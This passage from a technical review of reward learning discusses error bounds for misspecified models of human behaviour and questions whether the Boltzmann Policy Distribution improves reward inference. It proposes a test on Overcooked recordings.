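where π* is the person's real policy and π̃ is the model of it, both under the reward θ*. A more accurate model therefore gives a smaller upper limit on the error. The condition is that the log-probability of each action curves downward by at least a fixed amount, c, as the reward weights change. Roughly speaking, making chocolate more rewarding must never make a person who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. In experiments with simulated biases and with human data, Hong and colleagues found that small errors in the model did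 not lead to large errors in the reward.

Strong habits can violate this condition. If a commuter would take route A regardless of what they wanted, the probability of taking A doesn't depend on the reward, so its logarithm is flat instead of curved. The guarantee then doesn't limit how far off the inferred reward might be, and these habits are the hardest to tell apart from preferences.

### An untested expectation

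Laidlaw and Dragan expected the BPD to improve reward learning because it predicts people's behavior better than Boltzmann rationality does. They argued that if Boltzmann rationality can't explain behavior when the reward is known, it can't be trusted to infer an unknown reward. They left testing the BPD for reward learning to future work, and no later test has been found.

The first half of their argument is convincing, but better prediction doesn't guarantee better inference of the reward. In Ghosal and colleagues' case of short-sighted people, a model can fit behavior almost perfectly and still fail to identify the right reward. The transformer trained on random policies also predicted the full Overcooked recordings well without using the reward, and such a model can't help an observer choose between rewards.

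Researchers could test this directly on the existing Overcooked recordings by hiding the official score and using both the BPD and Boltzmann rationality to compare a few candidate rewards, such as delivering soup, filling pots or collecting dishes. They could then check whether each method picks the real score for most players, and how confident it is when it is wrong. They would need to leave out the "stay" actions. They should also repeat the comparison with several discount factors, because the commuter example suggests that this setting could determine whether a repeated mistake counts as weak or overwhelming evidence of a preference under the BPD.
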